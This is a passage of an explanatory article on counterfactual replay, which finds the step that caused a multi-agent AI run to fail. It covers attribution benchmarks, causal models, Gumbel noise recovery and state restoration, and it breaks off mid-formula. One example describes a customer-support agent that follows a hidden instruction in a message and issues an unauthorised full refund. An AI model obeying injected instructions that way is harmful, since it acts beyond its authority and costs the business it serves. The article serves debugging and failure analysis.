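# Counterfactual replay for finding which step caused an AI agent run to fail

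## What counterfactual replay is and what it is used for

Counterfactual replay is a way to find which step caused a run by AI agents to fail. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next. The model writes a message or calls a tool, such as a web search or a payment system, reads the result, and chooses again. To explain a failed run, an investigator uses its log to restore the agents and their surroundings to the moment just before a suspect step, replaces that step with a corrected one, and lets the agents continue. If the run now succeeds, that is evidence that the original step contributed to the failure. The method is called "counterfactual" because it tests what would have happened if that one step had been different.

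### How a run can fail without showing where

Many systems divide a task among several agents, each with its own role, instructions and tools. A run's trajectory is the ordered record of the agents' messages, tool calls and tool results. A step is one entry in the trajectory, such as a message or a tool call with its result.

In this invented example, four agents (a planner, a researcher, an analyst and a checker) have to find which of two shops sells a certain camera for less and give the price in euros. Shop A charges 480 euros. Shop B charges 500 dollars, which is 450 euros at 0.90 euros to the dollar, so the right answer is shop B at 450 euros. The agents take ten steps and give the wrong answer.

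| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the researcher for both prices |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens shop A's page, which lists 480 euros |
| 3 | Researcher | Opens shop B's page, which lists 500 dollars |
| 4 | Researcher | Reports "A: 480 euros, B: 500 euros" |
| 5 | Planner | Passes the two figures to the analyst |
| 6 | Analyst | Calculates a difference of 20 euros |
| 7 | Analyst | Reports that shop A is cheaper |
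| 8 | Planner | Drafts the answer "shop A, 480 euros" |
| 9 | Checker | Compares the draft with the researcher's report and approves it |
| 10 | Planner | Sends the answer |

The final answer names the wrong shop and contains no dollar sign. Someone reading the log backwards sees the checker's approval first, then the analyst's wrong verdict, and both look like mistakes. But the analyst's arithmetic is correct for the figures it received. The central difficulty of reading such logs, according to *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), is that a late step can look wrong only because it rests on an earlier error, or look reasonable while carrying that error forward.

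Ordinary software is often easier to debug than an AI agent. A traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail silently and show the consequences many steps later (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). The gap between an error and its visible consequences tends to grow when several agents interact. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, lists a made-up fact, a misrouted message and a wrong tool call as local errors that can spread through repeated rounds of interaction until their origin is hidden.

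A single agent's run can mislead an investigator in the same way. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and then sends the customer a courteous note. The tool call issues the harmful refund, but Shah argues that it is the wrong step to blame because the agent had already decided on the refund one step earlier.

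### Failure attribution and the decisive step

Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed automating it as a research problem and introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and step in each log.

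Their definition of that step is the one most later work uses. They assume that agents take turns, with exactly one acting at each step. A trajectory τ then alternates between states of the system and actions, and a function Z(τ) equals 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a failed run, replace the action of agent *i* at step *t* with a correct one, and call the resulting trajectory τ(*i*,*t*). The original action was a decisive error if

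Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(*i*,*t*)) = 0.

Several pairs (*i*,*t*) may pass this test. These pairs form the set C(τ), and the pair with the smallest *t* gives the decisive step. This is the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into success.

In the camera run, step 4 passes because the analyst should pick shop B if the researcher's report has the right currency. Step 9 probably passes too, since a checker that had looked at shop B's page would have sent the draft back. Step 10 passes trivially, because the correct action there is to send the right answer. Under the rule of taking the earliest step that passes, the failure is attributed to the researcher at step 4.

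Taken literally, the definition describes an experiment. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), also about multi-agent systems, gives the procedure, which is to keep everything before step *t* unchanged, replace the action at step *t* with the ideal one, and simulate the rest again with the same agents and the same order of turns. Most attempts to find the decisive step instead have a language model read the log and pick a step.

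Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. In the all-at-once version, the model receives the whole log and answers once. In the step-by-step version, it reads one entry at a time and stops at the one it labels the decisive error. In binary search, it repeatedly picks which half of the log contains the error, until one step remains. They ran each version with and without the task's correct answer in the prompt, on two sets of logs. One set had 126 logs from teams assembled by an algorithm, with at most ten steps each. The other had 58 logs from a hand-designed system, with up to 130 steps each.

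| Percentage of runs with the labelled step named | Algorithm-generated, answer given | Algorithm-generated, no answer | Hand-crafted, answer given | Hand-crafted, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Random guess | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The step-by-step version did best, with 14.2% averaged over the four columns. Naming the agent was easier: there the all-at-once version reached 53.5%.

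Those are the 2025 starting figures, and models have improved a good deal since. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with the all-at-once question on the 126 short logs. GPT-5.5 named the labelled step in 45.2% of them, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% over repeated runs. Random guessing scored 11.9% by its count, well below the 19.1% in the table. The lower figure is more plausible for logs that average about nine steps, so GPT-4o's short-log results were probably near chance rather than below it.

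The long logs remain harder. The best result Rafi and colleagues report on them is 29.1%, from a method that traces which steps depend on which.

It is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap is due to the models, because the annotators also worked by reading the logs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that someone who only reads a finished log cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. The paper notes that the field defines the decisive step by a counterfactual, but that much of its work never runs that counterfactual.

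### The bare procedure

An investigator who does want to run it needs five things:

- a log detailed enough to rebuild what each agent had seen and done;
- a way to restore the run to the point just before the chosen step, including any files, accounts or web pages that the agents had used or changed;
- a correction, meaning the message or tool call that takes the place of the original step;
- the same agents, with the same models, instructions, tools and order of turns;
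- an outcome check, meaning a test that sorts a finished run into success or failure.

To replay step 4 of the camera run, the investigator restores the run to the end of step 3, when the researcher has opened both pages but reported nothing. Steps 1 to 3, called the prefix, stay as logged. The investigator replaces the researcher's report with "A: 480 euros, B: 500 dollars, about 450 euros" and lets the four agents go on. The steps they then produce are the continuation, which may be shorter or longer than the original six steps. The outcome check compares the final answer with "shop B, 450 euros". If the two match, the correction has produced a flip, a change from failure to success.

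One successful replay is weak evidence that the changed step caused the failure, since language models choose their words partly at random and the agents might have recovered anyway. Investigators therefore usually repeat the replay. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses repeated replays to score diagnoses of single-agent runs. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, names one step and proposes one tool call to replace the agent's own. The testers reset the environment to its exact state before that step, execute the proposed call and show the agent the result. The agent then continues on its own. The testers repeat this several times, and the score is the fraction of replays in which the agent completes the task.

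According to *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), correcting the agents' instructions and rerunning the whole task costs more than counterfactual replay, and the result is hard to interpret because the new run may diverge from the old one for reasons unrelated to the change. Holding the prefix fixed removes the differences that would have arisen before the changed step, but not those that arise after it.

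### What people use it for

Debugging is the most direct use. A developer who knows that the researcher's report caused the failure can change the researcher's instructions and leave the checker alone. Shah built Causal Agent Replay for this purpose. It treats a run as a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each event depends on earlier events and on random noise.

Replay is also used to produce training data. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used it to label failed multi-agent runs automatically, then trained a small model on the labels to identify the responsible step from the log alone. The model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18% on the Who&When benchmark.

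The procedure can also turn successful runs into failed ones. Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When, started from successful runs, planted one error in each, and kept only those that then failed. *ReCast* (2026) counts 12,326 failed runs in it, from both single agents and teams. The label for each run is the step where the error was planted, so nobody has to guess it.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, though. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a method that ranks the steps of a log by their wording. The method found the exact step in 90.86% of the Who&When Pro runs used, which have planted errors, and in 27.06% of the natural failures in TraceElephant, a benchmark of 218 runs from three agent systems. Some of that gap arises because the natural runs are longer, averaging 27 steps against six, and because the method had far fewer of them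 to learn from.

Software teams can use replay to stop an old fault from returning. *Chronicle* (2026) turns a recorded incident into a regression test, a check that developers rerun whenever they change the code. The test runs new code at a few chosen points and uses the recording for everything else. The evaluation covered six recorded failures, so it demonstrates the technique but gives little evidence of how widely it applies.

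*Beyond Skill Evolution* applies a shortened form of replay to an agent's set-up, in particular to the rules for what the model sees of a long history. Its system edits the text the model sees at one decision, then samples the next action several times each from the original and edited text. Comparing next actions takes less computation than continuing each run to the end, but it doesn't show whether a different action would have made the task succeed.

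### Where the difficulties lie

Every part of the camera replay can go wrong. Restoring the run to the end of step 3 is easy when the log holds everything that matters, but it rarely does. Shop B may have changed its price since the original run, and if the agent had already placed an order, the shop's records would have changed too. *Chronicle* adds that hosted language models do not reproduce their own output exactly, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Rebuilding the prefix still reproduced the original failure more reliably than restarting the task in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of 536 failures in three multi-agent systems.

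Choosing the correction takes judgement. "500 dollars, about 450 euros" repairs only the researcher's mistake. "Shop B is cheaper, tell the user so" would also produce a flip, but that flip would reveal little about step 4 because the correction gives the agents the answer.

The agents generate the continuation afresh in each replay, so the outcome can vary by chance. Even if the investigator changes nothing, the checker might happen to open shop B's page and notice the dollar sign, and the run would succeed. One successful replay with a corrected step therefore does not show that the correction caused the success. To find out, the investigator has to replay the run repeatedly, both with and without the correction.

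Repeated replays are expensive. Replaying ten steps 20 times each takes 200 partial runs to diagnose one small failure, and the hand-crafted logs in Who&When have up to 130 steps. Some researchers avoid the expense by asking a language model to predict how the corrected run would have gone, but this has some of the same weaknesses as reading the log.

Interpreting the results is the hardest part. If correcting either step 4 or step 9 makes the camera run succeed, the decisive error under the definition is the researcher's. But a team that wants to prevent similar failures might do better to fix the checker, which could catch other errors too. In other runs, no single correction makes the task succeed, and some researchers doubt that every failure has a decisive step.

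## Stating the causal question: abduction, action and prediction

An investigator who asks whether the camera run would have succeeded with the right currency in the researcher's report could mean two things, because the agents' choices are partly random. The question could be what the agents would have done after step 4 with the same random draws as in the original run, or how often they would succeed with fresh draws. The answers can differ, so the investigator has to choose one question before running a replay. Causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, makes both questions precise by writing the run as a set of equations.

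### An agent run as a set of equations

A structural causal model consists of observed variables, noise variables and one function for each observed variable. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, write each equation as

Xᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ).

PAᵢ is the set of "parents" of Xᵢ, the other variables that affect it directly, and Uᵢ is a noise term that represents chance. The functions are deterministic, so anyone who knew every noise value could compute the whole sequence of events.

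Shah writes the run of a single agent as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y].

The state sₖ is everything the agent decides from at step k: its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the message history. The action aₖ is what the model draws from its probability distribution over possible actions, oₖ is the tool's result, and y is a score for the outcome. Shah leaves the randomness inside the distribution. With a separate noise term for each random draw, the equations become:

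- aₖ = f(sₖ, Uₖ), where Uₖ is the noise in the model's choice of words;
- oₖ = g(a₁, …, aₖ, Vₖ), where Vₖ is chance in the tool or the outside world, and earlier actions matter because they may have changed files or accounts;
- sₖ₊₁ = sₖ with aₖ and oₖ added;
- y = Y(τ), the outcome check.

In a run with several agents, f differs between agents because each has its own instructions and sometimes its own model. Researchers usually assume that the noise terms are independent, but this can fail. For example, if shop B's website goes down for an hour, the outage affects both the researcher at step 3 and the checker at step 9.

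An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Judea Pearl's notation do(X := x) means "set X to x, whatever its equation would have produced". Shah's tool lets the investigator intervene on a step in five ways: redraw the action from the same model, force a particular action, replace the result of the agent's tool call, edit the history, or swap in another model from that step on. Replacing the researcher's report in the camera run is a forced action, do(a₄ := "A: 480 euros, B: 500 dollars, about 450 euros").

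### The three steps on the camera run

Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. Abduction infers the noise from what happened, action replaces one equation, and prediction computes what follows. (Abduct-Act-Predict, a way of prompting language models, borrows these names, but there a model imagines the corrected run and nobody executes it.)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that only the checker acts at random after step 4. The analyst always names the shop with the lower figure. The checker's noise term U₉ is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If U₉ falls below a threshold, the checker opens shop B's page and catches the error. Otherwise it approves the draft. The threshold is 0.1 when both prices in the report carry a currency, and 0.4 when shop B's price has none, because the missing currency gives the checker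 a reason to look.

Abduction starts from the log, which shows that the checker approved the draft. Both prices carried a euro sign, so the threshold was 0.1 and U₉ must have been at least 0.1. Any value from 0.1 to 1 fits the log equally well.

In the action step, the investigator replaces the researcher's equation with a fixed text. After that, nothing depends on the noise that made the researcher misread the dollar sign.

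For prediction, the investigator runs the remaining equations with U₉ between 0.1 and 1. The last column of the table gives the results for three replacement texts. The middle column gives the success rate if the checker draws a new U₉ from the full range.

| Text in place of the researcher's report | Success with fresh draws | Success with the original draws |
|---|---|---|
| "A: 480 euros, B: 500 dollars, about 450 euros" | 100% | 100% |
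| "A: 480 euros, B: 500" | 40% | 33% |
| "A: 480 euros, B: 500 euros" (unchanged) | 10% | 0% |

With the full correction, the analyst names shop B, so the checker's draw doesn't affect the outcome. With the bare "500", the analyst still names shop A, and the outcome depends on the checker. With fresh draws, the run then succeeds 40% of the time. With the original draws, it succeeds only if U₉ is between 0.1 and 0.4, which is a third of the range that abduction left open.

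The contrast is clearest when the report is left unchanged. The same equations with the same noise must reproduce the failure, so the success rate is zero. With freshly drawn noise, the checker spontaneously recovers and opens the page in one run out of ten.

### Same draws or fresh draws

For a replacement text c, the two columns correspond to two probabilities:

- the how-often question: P(success | steps 1 to 3 as logged; do(a₄ := c));
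- the same-run question: P(success | all ten steps as logged; do(a₄ := c)).

Answering the same-run question involves using the failed continuation as evidence about the noise, but answering the how-often question does not. Oberst and Sontag describe the same contrast as retrospective versus forward-looking.

Strictly speaking, only the question of what would have happened in the same run is counterfactual. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) follow Pearl in separating three levels of causal reasoning: association (what tends to occur with what), intervention (what happens if someone changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in this case). They criticize research on language models for mixing these up. An intervention only produces new samples, which are not tied to the one the investigator is trying to explain.

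Published replay tools measure how often an outcome follows a changed step, even though many have "counterfactual" in their names. Shah's tool reruns the agent several times from the changed step and reports how the distribution of outcomes shifts. *ReplayRCA* reports the fraction of replays that succeed. A tool that runs a single continuation takes one sample from the same distribution.

REFLECT, a repair tool that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, is a partial exception. It reruns the agent at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word. This removes sampling noise, so the two questions should have the same answer. But if the original run used random sampling, the answer is about a slightly different agent from the one that failed.

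According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the how-often question needs repeated continuations and a matching control, while the same-run question needs exact replay, in which a restored run with no change reproduces the original bit for bit. They tested exact replay on 24 states of a benchmark whose tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. Although each restored copy started from the same random seed as the live run, the copies diverged from it in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had not recorded how far the program had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved and restored that position, every state matched. An investigator with this kind of record does not need abduction for the random draws it covers, because the noise is already known.

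The usual definition of the decisive step does not clearly fit either of the two questions. Zhang and colleagues require Z(τ(*i*,*t*)) = 0, which treats the corrected run as having a single outcome. That makes sense if the agents are deterministic or the noise stays fixed. With fresh draws, the same step passes the test in some replays and fails it in others, so the investigator has to replace the yes-or-no condition with a success rate.

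The better question depends on the purpose. A developer who wants fewer failures next month should ask how often, since the checker's luck in one past run will not recur. Someone assigning responsibility for a particular loss has more reason to ask about the same run. Oberst and Sontag give the example of medical malpractice cases, where the claimant must show that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the doctor's breach.

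### Recovering the noise behind a sampled token

Without a record of the random draws, the same-run question depends on abduction, and the noise to recover sits mostly in the language model's sampling. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling routine picks one. The Gumbel-max method is one such routine. For each token j it draws a noise value gⱼ from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, and then picks

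argmaxⱼ (log pⱼ + gⱼ),

the token with the highest total of log-probability and noise. The computer can produce a Gumbel value as −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. This method picks each token with exactly its probability pⱼ, so its output has the same statistics as any other correct sampler's.

The observed token limits what the noise could have been, because the chosen token's total must have exceeded all the others. Oberst and Sontag give two ways to draw noise that fits. The simpler is to draw complete sets of noise values and discard every set that would have picked a different token. The faster is to draw the winning total first, draw each losing total from a Gumbel distribution cut off at the winning total, and subtract log pⱼ from each total to get the noise. The investigator adds this noise to the log-probabilities after the correction and picks the token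 with the highest total. Many sets of noise fit one observed token, so the investigator repeats this to estimate a probability.

Suppose the researcher's model gave the token "euros" a probability of 0.6 after "B: 500", and drew it. Correcting the planner's request to warn that some shops list prices in foreign currency lowers that probability to 0.3. The model then writes "euros" again with probability 0.3 if the replay samples afresh, and with probability 0.5 if it keeps the noise from the original draw.

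The arithmetic goes as follows. Halving the probability takes log 2 off the winning total. A rival token j moves by the log of rⱼ, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it can overtake "euros" only if rⱼ is above 0.5. Averaging over the possible noise values gives the chance that no rival overtakes:

1 / (1 + c), where c = Σ pⱼ (rⱼ / 0.5 − 1),

and the sum covers the rivals with rⱼ above 0.5. If no rival lost more than half its probability, that means all of them. Their old probabilities add up to 0.4 and their new ones to 0.7, so c = 0.7/0.5 − 0.4 = 1, and the chance is one half.

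The chance is slightly lower if a rival loses more than half of its probability. Suppose "pounds" falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and "dollars" rises from 0.10 to 0.65. Then only "dollars" counts in the sum, so c is 0.10 × (6.5/0.5 − 1) = 1.2 and the chance drops to 0.45. It cannot go below about 0.42.

The same-run answer of 0.5 and the how-often answer of 0.3 are consistent. The model draws "euros" in 60% of original runs, and in half of those the same noise produces it again after the correction. In the other 40% it drew something else, and the same noise never produces "euros" after the correction, because the correction cut the probability of "euros" by the largest proportion. So "euros" appears in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of corrected runs. Oberst and Sontag prove that, in general, averaging the same-run answers over all possible original runs, including successful ones, gives the how-often answer.

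Ravfogel and colleagues extend the method from one token to whole texts and call it hindsight Gumbel sampling. They recover the noise for every position in an observed text and reuse it to generate the text again after a change. If the new text is longer than the original, they use fresh noise for the extra positions.

They tested this on two small models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, without agents or tools. In one test they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome. On 500 texts that began like random Wikipedia sentences, unrelated to the Louvre, the regenerated text differed from the original by about 10 to 15% in edit distance. On 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the regenerated versions said Rome and the others still said Paris. The rest of the sentence often changed as well, because small differences in early tokens add up.

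Those texts had at most 25 new tokens in the Wikipedia test, while an agent's continuation can have thousands. Each noise value is tied to a token position, so if the corrected report is one token longer than the original, every later noise value applies to a different point in the sentence. If the checker takes an extra step, its message may have no counterpart in the original run. Shah gives this as the reason Causal Agent Replay does not yet share random draws between the original and changed runs.

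### Why the noise model is a choice

The figure of 0.5 assumes that the sampler behaves like the Gumbel-max method. Other samplers give the same probabilities and different counterfactuals. Oberst and Sontag demonstrate this with four outcomes, and their numbers transfer easily to the checker. Suppose the change is a link to shop B's page in the planner's draft, and that it alters the checker's behaviour like this:

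| Checker's next action | Original draft | Draft with link |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the researcher to confirm | 0.25 | 0 |
| Approves the draft | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Opens shop A's page | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Opens shop B's page | 0.20 | 0.50 |

One possible sampler lays the four actions end to end between 0 and 1, in the order of the table, and draws one random number to pick among them. In the original run the checker approved, and approval covered the range from 0.25 to 0.50, so the number must lie there. With the link in the draft, that range corresponds to opening shop A's page. The checker opens the page, sees 480 euros as expected, and the run still fails.

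If shop B's page is listed before shop A's, approval still covers 0.25 to 0.50 in the original run, but with the link in the draft, that interval corresponds to shop B's page. The checker then sees the dollar sign and the run succeeds.

The two samplers assign the same probability as each other to every action, both before and after the change, so no number of replays could distinguish them. Yet under one sampler the link would certainly have made the checker look at the wrong shop, while under the other it would certainly have saved the run. By the formula above, the Gumbel-max method gives a third answer, in which the checker approves again with probability 0.77 and opens shop B's page with probability 0.23.

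Oberst and Sontag reject the answer with shop A's page as unreasonable, since the link made that action less likely and left approval as likely as before. They exclude it with a condition called counterfactual stability, under which an observed outcome can change to another only if the correction multiplied the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. The Gumbel-max method satisfies this condition because it keeps the noise fixed, so another outcome can replace the observed one only if its probability rises relative to the observed one's.

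Ravfogel and colleagues add an argument for Gumbel noise from the psychology of choice. In a model that Louis Thurstone published in 1927, a person choosing among options adds independent random noise to the value of each and takes the highest. If a language model chooses this way among more than two options, and all the noise comes from one distribution, only Gumbel noise reproduces its probabilities. But Ravfogel and colleagues concede that they adopt Thurstone's model largely because of precedent. Counterfactual stability does not single out the Gumbel-max mechanism either, because other mechanisms satisfy it. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) develops a broader family of mechanisms and a procedure for recovering their noise.

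Without a noise model, the same-run probability for the token that fell from 0.6 to 0.3 could be anything from 0 to 0.5. The upper limit is 0.5 because the token can come up both before and after the correction in at most 30% of cases, which is half of the 60% in which it came up originally. The lower limit is 0 because 0.6 and 0.3 add up to less than 1, so the two events might never coincide. The Gumbel-max figure of 0.5 is therefore the highest possible under any noise model. Similar reasoning bounds the probability that a step was necessary for a failure.

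This is a strong reason to prefer the how-often question in ordinary debugging. An investigator who doubts a how-often answer can run more replays, but more replays do not help with a same-run answer unless someone recorded the random draws.

The model of the surroundings can also be wrong. Oberst and Sontag applied their method to 1,000 simulated sepsis patients treated by a single decision-maker, and asked what would have happened under a different treatment policy. They deliberately left the patients' glucose levels out of the model they learned from the records. About 10% of the patients died but, according to the method, would most likely have lived under the new policy. The new policy was actually worse. In one case they examined closely, it stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Counterfactual replay avoids this error when it executes the real agents and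 tools instead of a learned model of them.

### What abduction needs from the language model

Hindsight Gumbel sampling needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, at every position in the original text and again at every position after the correction. The investigator also has to know the sampling settings. Ravfogel and colleagues show that the method works with common settings, such as restricting the choice to the k most likely tokens, as long as they are applied before the random draw.

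Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can get all of this, or can fix the random seed instead. Shah found that replays were exact when a local model ran with a fixed seed and handled one request at a time.

Companies that host models usually return the text and at most the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. Customers cannot save and restore the position in the random stream. Shah notes that some current models do not even accept a temperature setting. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be unavailable for hosted models, and it was unavailable on the one route they tried.

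One workaround is to recover the noise using a different model whose probabilities are available. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does this for student essays, where nobody can observe the process that produced the text. It uses a language model in place of the student, then uses the recovered noise to control how closely new text resembles the original. Noise recovered this way would be weaker evidence about an agent's failure, because noise that fits the substitute model's probabilities may not fit those of the model that wrote the message.

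### Effects that pass through other agents

When several agents take part, even an exact answer to either question doesn't show whether a correction works only by changing how another agent responds. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an AI system that suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who accepts or overrides them. The AI suggests treatment C and the patient does badly. If it had suggested treatment E, the patient might have recovered, but E may be no better than C. Suggesting E might have helped only by prompting the clinician to step in.

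The total counterfactual effect of an action is the probability of an outcome if the action is changed, given the whole log, minus the probability of that outcome without the change. Without the change, the outcome is the one in the log, so the second probability is 1 or 0. The effect also has a forward-looking version that ignores the log.

Comparing the logged run with a hybrid one isolates the part of the effect that passes through the clinician. In the hybrid, the AI still suggests C and its later suggestions stay as logged, but the clinician acts as they would have if the AI had suggested E and everyone had responded freely. Any difference in outcome must come from the clinician's changed behaviour.

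A follow-up, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), splits the total effect of changing an action into a part that passes through all the later decisions and a part that passes through the environment. To measure the environment's part, it takes the run in which the action is changed and later decisions respond, then puts the environment back as if the original action had stood while keeping the agents' changed decisions. The resulting drop in the outcome is the environment's part, and the two parts add up exactly to the total. They need not add up if the environment's part is instead measured by changing the action and keeping all later decisions as logged.

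In the worked example, the clinician follows the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment later fails. If the clinician had given drugs to raise blood pressure instead, the simulated patient would have had an 82% chance of recovering. Of the effect of this change, 45.6% comes from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards and 54.4% from the patient's changed condition.

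Triantafyllou and colleagues then divide the agents' part between the AI and the clinician using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each participant's contribution over all possible groupings. They suggest the clinician should bear 73.5% of the blame. The rest passes through the AI's later recommendations, which the clinician may have had no way to predict.

The split between effects through agents and effects through the environment also matters when agents use language models. In another experiment, a language model acted as planner and told two trained agents which objects to collect in a grid of cells. Forcing one of those agents to pick up a green object instead of a pink one had an effect through both the agents and the environment. Changing the planner's instruction so that the agent picked up the green object had the same total effect, but all of it passed through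 the agents, because the planner cannot move anything itself. The researcher in the camera run is like this planner, since its report affects only what the other agents do. The tool call from Shah's refund agent, however, moves money directly, whatever anyone does next.

Measuring each agent's effect separately can be misleading. Across 600 failed sepsis simulations, Triantafyllou and colleagues found 8,728 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. The clinician's and the AI's separate effects did not add up to their joint effect, with a gap of up to 95%. Shapley shares, by definition, do add up to the joint effect.

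All these figures are answers to the same-run question, so they depend on a noise model. The model used here assumes that each variable's possible values have an order, and that a larger noise value never gives an earlier value in that order. The checker's sampler with its actions laid end to end is a model of this type, and the order chosen for the actions determined whether the run succeeded. Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the sepsis experiments with five other random orders and reached similar conclusions, especially about the average split between agents and environment. This is more reassuring about the averages than about any single run.

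In the grid experiment, the researchers designed the random penalties to satisfy the assumption, and everything else, including the planner, was deterministic. Neither experiment tests the method on language models that sample their words at random. The researchers acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice and suggest reporting bounds instead of single figures.

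## Restoring the run to just before the suspect step

Answering either the same-run question or the how-often question starts with restoring the run to its state just before the suspect step. Giving the agents the task again, with the correction added to their instructions, tests something else.

### Why a full rerun is not a replay

Suppose the investigator restarts the camera task and tells the researcher to watch for foreign currencies. The planner may word its request differently this time, the researcher may find a euro price for shop B, and the checker may open the shop's page. If the run succeeds, any of these could be the reason. If it fails, it may fail in a new way unrelated to the dollar sign.

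*Chronicle* attributes differences between repeated runs to the models' own randomness, tools that read information that has since changed, and retries and routing decisions that alter how many times a step runs. *Repair or Resample?* repeated 54 successful runs by teams of agents three times each with the same settings, including a temperature of 0. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs failed at least once when repeated.

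A rerun can also succeed without fixing anything. In one task from the same study, the agents had to work out how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. They never found the weather records in the pages they retrieved, either in the original run or in the reruns. One rerun still passed the outcome check because the agents answered "30%", which they acknowledged was based on general historical patterns.

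### Three ways to rebuild the prefix

Restoring a run to just before the suspect step means restoring each agent's message history and the internal state of the program that coordinates the agents, such as whose turn it is. It also means restoring the outside files, accounts and databases that the agents may have changed. There are three main ways to do this, each with its own weakness.

| Method | How it rebuilds the prefix | What can go wrong |
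|---|---|---|
| Feed back recorded results | The agents' program runs again but receives its model replies and tool results from the log | Changes that the original steps made to the outside world are missing |
| Re-execute recorded actions | The tools run again with the logged inputs, and no model makes any choices | Tools may return something new, and a payment may go out twice |
| Load a snapshot | The investigator loads a copy of the state saved during the original run | Anything the snapshot left out is missing or wrong |

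Feeding recorded results back to the program rebuilds the message histories and the program's internal state without any new model calls. The replay software has to match each request from the program to the right record. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) computes a single hash from the request's instructions, messages, model name and tool descriptions, and returns the recorded reply with the same hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if any of the data changes. *Chronicle* matches by name and count, so the third call to a tool receives that tool's third recorded result.

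Both rules can fail. A lookup by content alone can't tell two identical requests apart because they have the same hash, even if shop B changed its price between them. Chronicle raises an error if the program calls a tool more or fewer times than in the log, but not if calls to different tools swap places. It also relies on the developers to mark every point where the program calls a model or tool or chooses a route, and any call they miss runs live without warning.

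Re-executing the actions can also restore the outside world if that world can be reset to its initial state. *ReplayRCA* does this for a single agent in the simulated back office of an online shop, where a tool always gives the same result for the same state and inputs. The software repeats the recorded actions from the start and checks that every result matches the log byte for byte before it changes a step.

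That check matters because repeating the same commands doesn't guarantee the same result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a study of shortened agent histories that re-executed recorded code to reach 590 points in various runs. The study verified that the two versions it compared had used the same list of commands, but not that they had reached the same state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no mismatches in their own small tests of that environment, but nobody has checked the 590 states.

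Snapshots avoid rerunning the prefix, so its side effects do not happen twice. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a copy of a single agent's working folder after every model call and every tool call. It does this so that a stuck agent can go back and try again, but a diagnostic replay needs the same mechanism. To restore a point, the software takes the message history from the log and returns the folder to its saved state, deleting new files, undoing edits and bringing back deleted files.

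Their list of what is not restored shows that even a careful snapshot can have many gaps. Network requests and calls to outside services cannot be undone. The rewind does not bring back empty folders or most file permissions, and it leaves files that hold secrets as they are. If the working folder is a Git repository, the agent's commits remain in the history after the files revert.

Programs that are still running cause further trouble because their memory must match the files on disk. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that rolling back only the files leaves a running program with data in memory that is no longer on disk, while rolling back only its memory leaves it working with files that have since changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into the first problem when they restored database files by copying them. The database software kept using its copy in memory and ignored the restored files without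 raising an error, and only a comparison of the restored data with the original revealed the problem.

### SymTrace, a complete replay system

*Repair or Resample?* feeds back recorded results, using a system called SymTrace that works with teams of agents. SymTrace first logs a run. It intercepts every request to a model or tool, passes the request on unchanged, and stores the request, the result and its position in the run. It also stores a graph of which events depended on which. The graph alone could permit several orders of events, so SymTrace records the actual order separately. The complete record is

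S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩,

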